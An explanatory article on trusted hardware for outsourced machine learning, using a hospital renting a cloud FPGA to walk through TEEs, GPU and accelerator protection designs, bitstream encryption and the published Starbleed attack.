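# Trusted hardware for outsourced machine learning

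## What outsourcing a model exposes, and the basic concepts of trusted hardware

Outsourced machine learning means training or running a model on hardware that another party owns and operates. Organisations do it because the chips that run neural networks quickly are expensive, and cloud companies rent them by the hour. But whoever operates a computer can ordinarily read and change whatever is in its memory, so outsourcing exposes the customer's data and model to the machine's operator for as long as the work lasts.

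Trusted hardware is meant to protect an outsourced model and its data from the owner of the machine that runs it. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot extract, blocks the rest of the machine from reading the data it is processing, and lets a remote customer check what it is running before sending anything. Intel, AMD, ARM and NVIDIA all make processors with such features. Another option is the field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip whose circuits are configured after manufacture by loading a file into it. A customer can build the neural network and its protection as one circuit on an FPGA.

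### A hospital, a model and a rented chip

Suppose a hospital wants a neural network to classify patient scans. It buys a trained model from a software company, which also designs the circuit that runs the model on an FPGA. The hospital rents the FPGA from a cloud provider. The chip maker that manufactured the FPGA put a secret key in it. The fifth party is the attacker, who could be an administrator at the cloud provider, an intruder who has taken over its servers, a technician with a probe in the data centre, or the provider itself. The host is the server that the FPGA plugs into, including its operating system, drivers and administrators, and it is safest to assume that the attacker controls all of it.

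*ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021), a proposal for protecting work on cloud FPGAs, divides the roles in much the same way. In its scheme, the hospital has to trust the chip maker and the software company, but not the cloud provider. Trusting the software company is risky because the company wants to keep its circuit secret. The hospital will therefore load a design it cannot read, and a dishonest design could pass the scans directly to the host.

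| What is at stake | Whose it is | If the attacker reads it | If the attacker changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient scans | Hospital | Patients lose their medical privacy | The network classifies a doctored image, or the wrong patient's |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Software company | A thief can run the model without paying | The model misjudges scans, perhaps only certain ones |
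| Intermediate results | Hospital and software company | They can give away scans or weights | The final classification is wrong |
| Classifications | Hospital | A diagnosis leaks | A doctor acts on a false result |
| Circuit design | Software company | A rival copies it | The new circuit can leak everything it handles |

None of this is very difficult on an unprotected server. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) note in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* that the machine doing the computing has direct access to incoming data. An operator can follow the agreed procedure exactly, return correct answers, and still read everything. Tampering can be just as hard to notice. Mo and colleagues cite work in which attackers lowered a model's accuracy just by interfering with the order in which a machine ran the parts of a program, without touching the data or the weights.

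If the hospital also trained the model on the rented machine, its training records would be exposed too. Some of that exposure would continue after training, because an attacker can sometimes work out from the finished model whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. This is called membership inference.

Even when trusted hardware works as designed, it does not stop attacks made through a model's normal inputs and outputs. A customer with ordinary access can send a model many queries and train a copy on the answers, so the hospital itself could in principle steal the model it rents. Someone can also add faint, deliberate noise to a scan before it reaches the machine, so that the model misclassifies an image that looks normal to a person.

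### Why a contract is not enough

Customers usually rely on an operator's promise to protect their data from the operator itself. Companies that run AI models for others, known as inference providers, often offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not routinely store a customer's requests and the model's replies once processing ends.

In November 2026 the security company Dragos published a test of such promises. Between July and November, its researchers had sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials for empty accounts, so any use of them meant that somebody had read the prompt (Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, reported that three providers had been breached, prompts had been stolen, and zero-retention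 settings had made no difference (Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

None of the three providers had noticed the theft, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the intruder took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the copying must have happened as requests arrived, before the provider decided what to store. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

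Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, switched on request logging and collected what customers sent. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts that Dragos had marked as not for collection or retention. One link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent. The Hacker News reports that the researchers had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the prompt.

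OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards customers' requests to many providers, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Two days later, the model developer MiniMax acknowledged that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests, and had logged the addresses and visited some of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest from the anoni.net community, MiniMax has since switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, and it found no sign that prompts or replies had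 otherwise reached third parties.

A contract binds only those who sign it. The intruders had signed nothing, and a customer may not know that the chain includes a reseller. Even when a provider breaks its word, a contract helps only after somebody finds out, which here took months of planting bait. Such bait catches only people who use what they read, so three is the minimum number of breaches. The prompts were text for language models rather than scans on a rented FPGA, but both have the same weak point. Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that this protection disappears once a model starts processing the data, which then sits in memory in readable form.

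### Why cryptography alone has been too slow

Cryptographic methods let a server compute on data without ever holding it in readable form. With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts a scan, the server does arithmetic directly on the encrypted numbers, and only the hospital can decrypt the answer. In secure multi-party computation, two or more parties split the data into random-looking shares and exchange messages to compute the result together without seeing one another's inputs. Unlike trusted chips, both methods give strong guarantees without requiring any trust in the remote hardware.

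The difficulty has been overhead, which Zhao and colleagues judged prohibitive for homomorphic encryption in most real applications. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural-network accelerator with built-in encryption and compares it with two multi-party protocols. Relative to the same work without protection, CrypTFLOW2 took about 100 times as long, DELPHI about 1,000 times, and an FPGA prototype of GuardNN 1.01 times. At those ratios, a scan that takes a tenth of a second unprotected would take about ten seconds with CrypTFLOW2 and a minute and forty seconds with DELPHI, while GuardNN would add no noticeable delay.

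The comparison is rough because the multi-party figures come from a small network sorting tiny images into 100 classes, while the FPGA figure comes from a much larger network on full-size photographs, and the FPGA prototype kept data secret without checking it for tampering. Even allowing for these differences, a gap of two or three orders of magnitude remains. The ratios explain why engineers turned to trusted chips, but they don't show how fast private inference is in 2026. Both protocols date from 2020, and Hua and colleagues already cited a proposal for special hardware that would cut homomorphic inference to hundreds of milliseconds. They also considered multi-party computation suitable where speed matters less. Trusted hardware is faster, but it requires trusting the chip maker as well.

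### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated computing environment designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The industry calls this way of protecting data in use "confidential computing."

How much protection a TEE gives depends on its trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly and honestly for the protection to hold. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the operating system, the drivers, the storage and login systems, and the staff with keys to the building. Zhao and colleagues point out that the Linux kernel alone has about 25 million lines of code and that people find hundreds of vulnerabilities in it every year. The whole GuardNN prototype had about 22,000 lines. A smaller codebase has fewer places for mistakes, but a single mistake can still break the protection.

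Two incidents from the same November show how a TCB fails in practice. NEAR AI sells inference inside TEEs, and an intruder broke into one of its servers through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), on 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. The chip had not failed, but SGLang ran inside the protected area and so belonged to the TCB, as Miller observes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). Miller also describes a breach at Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference and was apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. Phala's server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

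A customer therefore needs evidence that the protection is on and that it is protecting the right code. The checks that provide this evidence all start from the root of trust, which is a secret key and fixed circuitry in the chip. For the hospital, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. When the chip starts, its fixed circuitry computes a fingerprint of the first piece of software or configuration before letting it run. That piece does the same for the next, and so on up to the application. This is secure boot. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
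2. The hospital sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs that number together with the fingerprints, using a private key that never leaves it. The signed statement is a remote attestation, by which a chip proves to a distant user what it is and what it has loaded.
3. The hospital checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. The random number rules out an old statement from a time when the chip was running something else.
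4. If everything matches, the hospital and the chip agree on a shared key, and only then does the hospital send scans, in encrypted form.

An attestation identifies the code and is silent about its quality. SGLang could have matched its published fingerprint perfectly and still had the flaw.

A large model does not fit in the chip's own memory, so data has to leave the chip during computation. Encryption alone would hide the data but would not stop an attacker from corrupting it. Authenticated encryption also detects any change to the encrypted data, usually with a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed tag that the chip stores beside the data and checks when reading it back. A tag alone does not prevent a replay attack, in which the attacker substitutes an old copy of the data for the current one. For example, the attacker could save one patient's encrypted classification with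 its tag and return both when the chip asks for the next patient's. The old tag would still be valid, so the chip also has to track which version of the data is current.

Encryption does not protect against side channels, which leak information through timing, memory addresses, power use or radiation. These are a practical concern for a hospital, since Hua and colleagues cite an attack that recovered the input image from a neural-network accelerator's power use.

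### How an FPGA differs from a processor

A processor runs programs on fixed circuits by fetching instructions from memory and carrying them out in sequence. It switches between programs many times a second, so a confidential program and a hostile one take turns on the same circuits. Processor TEEs are designed around this switching and have special instructions for entering and leaving the protected area.

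An FPGA is instead a grid of small lookup tables, multipliers and memory blocks, connected by switchable wiring. A configuration file, called the bitstream, fills in the tables and sets the switches so that the chip behaves as a particular circuit. The computation is spread across the chip. For the hospital's network, hundreds of multipliers each combine a value from the scan with a weight and pass the product to a nearby adder. Using more of the chip's area increases speed. In the GuardNN prototype, going from 128 multiplier blocks to 1,024 raised the throughput of ResNet, a standard image classifier, from 8.1 to 35.3 images a second.

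The bitstream is therefore the program, so anyone who can read it can try to reconstruct the software company's design, and anyone who can alter it controls what the chip does with the scans. The weights are normally sent separately, as data.

A customer who rents an FPGA gets only part of the grid. Zhao and colleagues describe Amazon's F1 service as of 2021, when each server had up to eight FPGAs, each with 64 gigabytes of attached memory. Amazon reserved part of every chip for its shell, the cloud provider's permanent circuitry, through which the customer's circuit reaches memory and the host. The customer's bitstream went into the remaining region by partial reconfiguration, which means loading a new circuit into one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps running. The shell acts like an operating system and has a legitimate purpose, since a malicious circuit could otherwise damage the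 chip or attack the provider's network.

For the hospital, though, the shell means that the cloud provider controls part of the chip. Every connection out of the customer's region runs through the shell, so the circuit has to encrypt scans, weights and results before they leave the region. The circuit also cannot bypass the shell to reach the chip's built-in security hardware. It has no equivalent of the special instructions that a processor provides for its TEE, and it cannot even rely on the chip for the trustworthy random numbers it needs to make keys.

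## Choosing the hardware and deciding what to trust

The hospital and the software company must first decide which chips may handle scans and weights in readable form. Those chips become part of the TCB, and everything else should receive only data it cannot read. The candidates are a confidential processor and an accelerator, which is a chip built for heavy arithmetic, such as a GPU or an FPGA running a neural-network circuit.

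### Everything in a processor enclave

The simplest option is to run the whole network in an enclave, a protected region that a processor sets aside for one program. This keeps both the scans and the weights hidden. Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), encrypts the enclave's memory and checks it for tampering. The hospital has to trust the processor and the code in the enclave, but not the operating system, the memory chips or the cloud provider's staff.

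Processor enclaves are slow. In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) ran MobileNet, a small image classifier, at 16 images a second in an SGX enclave and 900 on an unprotected GPU. SGX processors of the time protected only 128 megabytes of memory, while VGG16, a larger classifier, needs about 550, so the processor had to keep moving encrypted data in and out. More memory alone would not close the gap. When Hua and colleagues simulated an enclave with unlimited protected memory, one processor core performed 0.81 billion operations a second on VGG16, compared with 139 billion for their FPGA prototype, so even a few dozen cores would be much slower than the prototype.

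### Borrowing an untrusted GPU

Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In VGG16, the nonlinear functions take only about 1.5% of the computation. Tramèr and Boneh's system, Slalom, keeps the nonlinear functions in the enclave and sends the multiplications to an untrusted GPU. The enclave has to hide the scan from the GPU and catch any wrong answers the GPU returns.

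The enclave hides each input from the GPU by adding a random mask to it. If x is the input, m the mask and W the weights, then (x + m)W = xW + mW. The enclave computes mW in advance, sends x + m to the GPU, and subtracts mW from the result to get xW.

Here is the same calculation with single numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Take a pixel of 7, a weight of 3 and a mask of 98. The enclave computes 3 × 98 = 294 in advance and keeps the remainder, 92. The masked pixel is 7 + 98 = 105, which leaves 4. The GPU multiplies 4 by 3 and returns 12. The enclave subtracts 92 to get −80, then adds 101 to get 21, which is 3 × 7. The GPU received only the 4, which any pixel value could have produced with some mask. This hides the pixel as well as any encryption could, provided that the enclave never uses a mask twice. Slalom does the same with a prime near 16.8 million, after rounding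 inputs and weights to whole numbers. The rounding lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Slalom checks for wrong answers with a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the GPU returns a matrix C as the product AB. Recomputing AB in the enclave would make outsourcing it pointless, so the enclave picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr.

Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The correct product C has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). With r = (2, 5), Br is (4, 17) and A(Br) is (38, 80). Cr is also (38, 80), so the enclave accepts the answer. If the GPU had returned 13 instead of 12, Cr would be (38, 85), and the enclave would reject the product.

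The vector r has to stay secret, because an attacker who knew it was (2, 5) could return (15, 10) as the second row, which is wrong but still gives 80. If the attacker doesn't know r, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/n, where n is the number of values from which the enclave draws each entry of r. Slalom draws from about a million values and runs the test twice per layer. For a 50-layer network, the chance of accepting any wrong result is below one in 22 billion.

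The test takes little computation because it multiplies matrices only by vectors. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, it needs about three million multiplications, while the ordinary method of computing the product needs a billion. The weights, here B, stay the same from scan to scan, so Slalom saves more by having the enclave compute Br once and keep it in place of the weights. This cuts the memory the enclave needs for VGG16 from 550 megabytes to 36.

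On VGG16, Slalom processed 20.3 times as many images a second as the enclave by itself with checking alone, and 10.7 times as many with both checking and masking. A MobileNet variant adapted to the method was 4.1 times as fast with both. The enclave by itself is slow, however, and *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) put Slalom at about a tenth of the speed of an unprotected GPU, because the enclave has to mask and unmask the data at every layer.

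The measured speeds also leave out preparation time. Each scan uses up a fresh set of masks, and for each mask the enclave has to compute mW itself, which is the multiplication Slalom was meant to outsource. Slalom therefore only moves this work to quieter hours. That could suit a hospital that scans by day and leaves the machine idle at night, but a service that is busy around the clock would gain little from masking. Xie, Ren and Sun (2020), in *Customizing Trusted AI Accelerators for Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, criticise Slalom for reporting neither the preparation time nor the total delay for a request.

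A more serious problem for the hospital's purchased model is that the GPU needs the weights in readable form. Masking them too would not work in the same way. If n is the mask on the weights, the product (x + m)(W + n) contains the term xn. The enclave cannot compute xn in advance because it depends on the scan, and computing it when the scan arrives takes as much work as computing xW. Slalom fits a cloud provider that runs its own model or a public one, but here it would expose the software company's weights to the provider.

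Training is harder still because the weights change after every batch of examples, so a stored mW or Br is soon out of date. The weights also vary more in size during training, which makes rounding to whole numbers harder. Tramèr and Boneh note that Freivalds' test would still work on the multiplications in training, perhaps with very large batches to spread the test's computation over more examples, but they leave private training as an open problem.

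### Trusting a second chip

A driver in the operating system controls an ordinary GPU, so whoever controls the operating system can read the GPU's memory or replace its code. To bring the GPU inside the trust boundary, designers have to keep the operating system from doing this, either by changing the processor or by changing the GPU.

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a design that changes the processor and moves the GPU driver into its own enclave. New processor circuitry lets only that enclave access the GPU's controls. It also freezes the routing on PCI Express (PCIe), the link between processor and GPU, so that the operating system cannot divert traffic to an impostor device. The customer's program encrypts its data, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival.

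Because the GPU itself is unmodified, its memory holds the scans and weights in readable form. HIX therefore excludes from its threat model an attacker who reads that memory directly or uses special hardware to inject messages into the PCIe link. Xie and colleagues say it also excludes eavesdropping on the link, although HIX does encrypt the customer's data as it crosses. With an emulated processor and a real GPU, HIX slowed a set of general GPU programs by 26% on average. The slowdown depends on how much data a program moves. A large matrix multiplication took about 6% longer, and one data-heavy program took 154% longer.

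*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) changes the GPU and leaves the CPU as it was. The driver stays in the untrusted operating system but can no longer edit the tables that assign GPU memory to programs. It has to send each request to the GPU's command processor, the controller that accepts work for the chip. The command processor records who owns each piece of memory and blocks any request that would open one customer's memory to another. The GPU also has its own key for attestation. The customer's program still runs in a CPU enclave or on a machine at the customer's site.

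Graviton protects against a technician who listens in on the PCIe link or the server's memory. It does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, because server GPUs stack their memory inside the chip package, where it is extremely hard to probe. Volos and colleagues do not consider a dishonest assembler who slips a malicious chip into the package. On emulated hardware, Graviton slowed three test programs by 17% to 33%. The 17% figure, for training a small image network, assumes an encryption engine whose effect the team estimated without building it. Without that engine, training took 53% longer.

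Graviton's assumption fails for the many accelerators that keep their memory in separate chips on the circuit board. For these, Xie and colleagues left the processor unchanged, added an encryption engine to an open-source accelerator, and treated all memory outside the two chips as untrusted. In simulation, ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet, took 8% longer. Layers that use each weight only once per image took 5.4 times as long, mainly because the circuit that computes the MACs was slow.

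All three designs need a chip maker's cooperation. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue for building GPU protection in software, partly because new hardware takes a long time to arrive. In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim propose building it from existing CPU enclaves. NVIDIA has since added TEE features to some of its GPUs, so customers no longer depend on research prototypes.

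Accelerators without built-in protection can still be brought inside the trust boundary if a trusted device controls access to them. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways to arrange this across a data centre. Sending all traffic through one controller creates a bottleneck, and requiring a TEE in every machine excludes older accelerators. The paper settles on a mixed design in which machines with TEEs communicate directly over encrypted links, and the rest sit behind a security controller in a tamper-detecting container, much as in HETEE, an earlier design for a single rack. The customer then has to trust whoever built the controller and sealed the container.

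### Leaving the processor out

Protecting a processor and an accelerator together requires a TEE on each, a secure channel between them, and an attestation that covers both, which may come from different manufacturers. Hua and colleagues regard that as too much to trust, so GuardNN puts only the accelerator inside the trust boundary.

This is possible because an accelerator does few things. The first version of Google's TPU, a chip for neural networks, had only about a dozen instructions, five of them important. The software that schedules a neural network is complicated, but it can stay on the untrusted host as long as no instruction makes the accelerator release secrets unencrypted. The design treats all memory outside the chip as untrusted, so the accelerator encrypts what it stores there. If NEAR AI had been able to use this design, SGLang could have run outside the boundary, and the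 intruder would have found only encrypted requests.

GuardNN treats the network's structure as public and does not cover attacks that measure the chip's power use or radiation. Its FPGA prototype also lacked secure remote attestation of the bitstream, which AMD's Xilinx FPGAs did not then support. A hospital could have sent the prototype encrypted scans but could not have checked that the chip was running GuardNN rather than an imitation.

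### An FPGA with its own security processor

A security processor on the FPGA can fill that gap. It holds the keys, checks the design and signs the attestation, while separate circuits run the neural network. ShEF takes this approach for cloud FPGAs, and *BYOTEE* (Armanuzzaman and Zhao, 2022) does something similar on a board that costs about $130.

With BYOTEE (Build Your Own Trusted Execution Environments), a developer lists the processor, memory and connections that a program needs, and the tools generate an enclave on the FPGA with only those parts. The enclave's processor is made from the FPGA's configurable logic. A small piece of firmware decrypts and checks the program, runs it, and can attest to the bitstream, the firmware, the program, and its inputs and outputs. No other program shares the enclave's processor, which rules out attacks through a shared cache (the small, fast memory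 inside a processor).

Armanuzzaman and Zhao also tried a cold-boot attack, in which someone reads a memory chip just after a power cut, before its contents fade. They stored a picture in both the board's external memory and the FPGA's own memory, then cut the power. They could still recover picture data from the external memory after short power cuts, but the FPGA's memory held only zeros because the chip clears it when power returns. BYOTEE exchanges inputs and outputs with the host through external memory, so the hospital would have to encrypt its scans separately.

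The board's FPGA has only 225 kilobytes of memory, far too little for the hospital's network. The board's security processor is also slow, taking about 2.2 seconds to decrypt 10,000 bytes. At that rate, decrypting the weights of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, would take about an hour and a half, assuming one byte for each of its 25.5 million weights. GuardNN's prototype, which has dedicated encryption circuits, imported a ResNet's weights in 8 milliseconds. The security processor should therefore manage the keys, and faster circuits should handle bulk data.

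| Arrangement | Who must be trusted | Is off-chip memory trusted? | Physical attacks covered | Changes to silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor enclave (SGX) | Processor maker, author of the enclave code | No | Reading or altering memory | None |
| Enclave with untrusted GPU (Slalom) | Same as above | No, but the weights are exposed | Same, for scans only | None |
| Enclave with trusted GPU (HIX) | Processor and GPU makers, author of the driver | The GPU's memory is | None against the GPU or its link | Processor |
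| Enclave with trusted GPU (Graviton) | Processor and GPU makers, author of the enclave code | Only memory inside the GPU package | Probing the link or server memory | GPU |
| Enclave with trusted accelerator (Xie and colleagues) | Processor and accelerator makers, author of the enclave code | No | Probing the link or any memory | Accelerator |
| Accelerator alone (GuardNN) | Accelerator's designer and maker | No | Probing the link or any memory | New accelerator, or none on an FPGA |
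| FPGA with security processor (BYOTEE) | FPGA maker, authors of the circuit, firmware and start-up code | No, but inputs and outputs may be exposed | Cold-boot attacks on secrets inside the FPGA | None |

Side channels remain a weak point throughout. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues) demonstrated a new side-channel attack and concluded that the GPU TEEs proposed up to then did not deal with the problem.

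The hospital's situation rules out some of these options. Slalom would expose the software company's weights, and HIX would not stop a technician with a probe. Graviton's approach needs memory inside the chip package, so it would not work on a rented FPGA with separate memory chips. GuardNN's boundary fits that hardware best, with a security processor to attest the design.

### Whether a smaller trusted base is safer

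One argument for a custom FPGA design is its small codebase. Hua and colleagues contrast the 21,800 lines of code in GuardNN's prototype with millions for a processor enclave. Armanuzzaman and Zhao similarly compare the 10,727 lines of trusted software behind their copy-protected music player with the 83,000 lines in Gramine, a system for running ordinary programs in SGX. The Gramine figure does not include a music player.

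GuardNN's code is mostly new, which is a reason to trust it less. About 9,000 of its lines come from an existing open-source accelerator, but the project added the other 12,800 for its protection circuits and firmware. Few outsiders have had reason to attack these additions. Linux has many known vulnerabilities partly because many people look for them, so a lack of known flaws in GuardNN is only weak evidence that it is secure.

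The line counts are also incomplete. GuardNN's figure is for a prototype that does not check data for tampering, and Hua and colleagues put the full design at tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. BYOTEE's figure covers software but omits the circuits of the processor that runs it. Neither figure includes the design tools that turn source code into a bitstream, and a fault in those tools could change the circuit without changing the source.

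The size of a TCB matters because it determines whether anyone can check all of it. A small team could read GuardNN's code closely, but not the tens of millions of lines in the Linux kernel. Mathematical proof of correctness is also more realistic for a small circuit, though Armanuzzaman and Zhao left such proofs out of scope. A small TCB is probably safer than a large one of the same age and quality, but an unaudited small design is not clearly safer than a large one that experts have attacked for years. The hospital cannot audit the design itself because the design is secret. It would need an independent auditor to read the source, build the bitstream and publish its fingerprint.

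### Circuits that can change after manufacture

An FPGA also lets the designer repair or tailor its security circuits after the chip has been sold. If a GPU's protection circuits turn out to have a flaw that new firmware cannot fix, customers have to wait for the next chip. The software company could fix the same flaw on an FPGA by sending out a new bitstream.

A hospital could also adjust the protection to the job. Hua and colleagues found that going from three encryption engines to four would cut GuardNN's largest slowdown from 3.1% to 1.9%. A hospital worried about power measurements could ask for added countermeasures and accept a slower or larger circuit. Developers can also test a design with a debugger and remove it before shipping, so that attackers can't exploit it. Removing the debugger also makes the circuit smaller. One BYOTEE enclave used 5,255 lookup tables with a debugger and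 2,232 without it.

Each repair changes the bitstream's fingerprint. Someone the hospital trusts has to tell it the new fingerprint, and the hospital has to stop accepting the old one, or an attacker could load the flawed version again. A new bitstream cannot repair the circuitry that stores the chip's secret key and accepts new bitstreams, because that circuitry is permanent.

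## Encrypting and signing the FPGA configuration

Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off. They reload the bitstream at the next start, usually from a flash memory chip on the same board. Anyone who can reach the board can copy that memory or record the data on its way to the FPGA.

A copied bitstream is useful because people can turn it back into a circuit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of hardware reverse engineering, outlines the method. An analyst works out from the configuration bits what each logic element does, then follows the switch settings to find which elements connect. The chip's grid is so regular that a pattern decoded once often applies throughout. Some details stay ambiguous, such as whether a component is unused or just has its default settings.

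An attacker who can also change the bitstream can add hidden circuits that leak data, replace the entire design, or choose settings that create short circuits and destroy the chip (Ender, Moradi and Paar, *The Unpatchable Silicon*, 2020). FPGA makers introduced bitstream encryption around 2000 to prevent such attacks, and most mainstream chips now have it.

### From key generation to a running circuit

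Assume for now that the software company has physical possession of the FPGA before the chip goes to the data centre. The chip is a Xilinx UltraScale or UltraScale+, together written UltraScale(+). AMD bought Xilinx in 2022. With every protection turned on, the process runs as follows.

1. The company generates a random 256-bit key for AES, the standard cipher, and a pair of RSA keys. The private RSA key makes signatures, and the public key checks them.
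2. It writes the AES key into the chip through JTAG, a port for testing and programming.
3. It programs a hash of the public key into fuses, which are tiny links on the chip that change permanently. The hash takes only 384 bits, while the key itself takes at least 2,048.
4. It encrypts the bitstream with the AES key and signs the encrypted version with the private RSA key. The finished file carries the signature and the public key.
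5. It programs two more fuses. One makes the chip refuse unencrypted bitstreams, and the other makes it refuse bitstreams without a valid RSA signature.
6. When the chip starts, its configuration engine (the permanent circuitry that loads bitstreams) compares the public key in the file with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it uses that key to check the signature.
7. If the signature is valid, the engine decrypts the design and starts the circuit.

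In an example with small numbers, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the bitstream is 4. The company computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The chip computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the bitstream so that its hash becomes 5, the remainder no longer matches it. Forging a signature requires the private key, which anyone can work out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. A real RSA key uses a number with more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can factor.

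The signature covers the whole design, so the chip needs all of it before it can finish the check. The bitstream for one large Xilinx chip has about 150 million bits, or 19 megabytes. *JustSTART* (Ender, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) explains that UltraScale(+) chips save space by writing the unchecked design straight into the fabric, the grid of configurable logic, without starting it. After the check, the engine reads back each piece of the design, decrypts it and returns it to the same place.

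Whoever generates the AES key can also decrypt the design. *BOLT* (2025), a proposal for an accelerator that hides which records a program looks up, describes the same order of checks but has the chip maker generate the keys during manufacturing. A software company that accepted this arrangement would have to trust the chip maker with its design as well as with the chip itself.

### Where the chip keeps the AES key

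UltraScale(+) chips can store the AES key in battery-backed memory or in fuses. According to AMD's *Using Encryption and Authentication* (2023), the key cannot be read back from either, and the chip's AES circuit works only on bitstreams, so a customer's design cannot use it to decrypt anything else.

Battery-backed memory allows the owner to replace or erase the key. Some FPGAs erase it automatically when their voltage or temperature sensors detect tampering. But every board needs a working battery, and the chip cannot load its design if the key is lost. In *JustSTART*, Ender and colleagues found undocumented configuration settings that erased the key at the next power cycle. An attacker could use them to disable the chip but would learn nothing about the design.

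Fuses need no battery, but Xilinx (2020) warns that a key stored in them cannot be changed or erased. If the key leaks, the owner cannot replace it on that chip.

Some chips have a third option, the physically unclonable function (PUF). This circuit turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number unique to each chip. The chip uses the number to encrypt the AES key and stores only the encrypted form, which AMD calls a black key. Someone who reads the fuses under a microscope then gets a key they can't decrypt without that chip's working PUF.

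A key in any of the three stores is harder to extract if the chip rarely uses it. In AMD's newer Versal family, the designer can encrypt each part of the configuration under a different key. The stored key then has to process only 384 bits, according to AMD's *Encrypting Versal Device Partitions* (2026), which leaves less data for an attacker who measures power use or probes the chip with a laser.

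The key protects only the bitstream. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on small devices, points out that weights loaded separately from external memory need their own protection. The software company's weights are loaded this way, so the key does not protect them.

### Why the chip needs both encryption and authentication

Encryption without authentication hides a design but lets an attacker change it without reading it. In counter mode, a common way of using AES, the chip generates a stream of random-looking bits from the key and flips each data bit that lines up with a 1 in the stream. If four configuration bits are 0110 and the stream is 1011, the encrypted bits are 1101. An attacker who flips the last one turns them into 1100, which the chip decrypts to 0111, so the attacker has changed a chosen configuration bit without knowing the key. Much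 of a bitstream's header is publicly documented, so an attacker can often tell which bit to flip.

If the configuration is signed but not encrypted, the chip would reject altered bits, but anyone could read and copy the design. Some owners would accept this. A company that published its circuit for outsiders to audit, for example, would care only that the chip ran the published version.

AES-GCM, which adds a message authentication code to counter mode, encrypts and authenticates the bitstream with one key. The chip must hold this key, which also creates valid tags, so an attacker who extracts it can forge bitstreams as well as read them. With RSA signatures, the chip holds only a hash of the public key, and the private key stays with the company.

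If the engine verifies the file before decrypting it or following any instructions in it, it rejects altered data without acting on it. This order also prevents an attacker from feeding the AES circuit chosen inputs while measuring its power use.

### Starbleed

Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips, which preceded UltraScale(+), handled encryption and authentication in the wrong order. They used AES-256 for encryption and an HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, to detect changes. Both algorithms are respected, and Starbleed, the attack Ender, Moradi and Paar published in 2020, doesn't break either of them.

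A bitstream contains commands for the configuration engine as well as the design itself. The older engines executed these commands as they decrypted them and checked the HMAC only at the end. Ender and colleagues found that an altered file could make the engine write a piece of the decrypted design to an externally readable register. The chip then detected the invalid HMAC tag and reset itself, but the reset did not clear that register, so an attacker could read the decrypted data without the key.

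Each attempt revealed 32 bits and took 7.9 milliseconds. Recovering the whole bitstream of one mid-sized chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the team estimated about 10 hours for a much larger one. On Virtex-6, the register was two bits too short, so the recovered design had gaps.

Xilinx also made the mistake of putting the HMAC key inside the encrypted bitstream. An attacker who used the leak to decrypt the file could therefore make valid tags for an altered design and load it onto the chip, which would accept it as genuine.

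Earlier attacks on these chips required an oscilloscope or a laser microscope. Starbleed requires the encrypted file and access to a port through which the chip loads its configuration. Ender and colleagues note that an attacker could get this access remotely if a networked controller on the board drives the port. A cloud host may well have this access, so Starbleed would be a serious risk to the hospital if its provider still used these chips.

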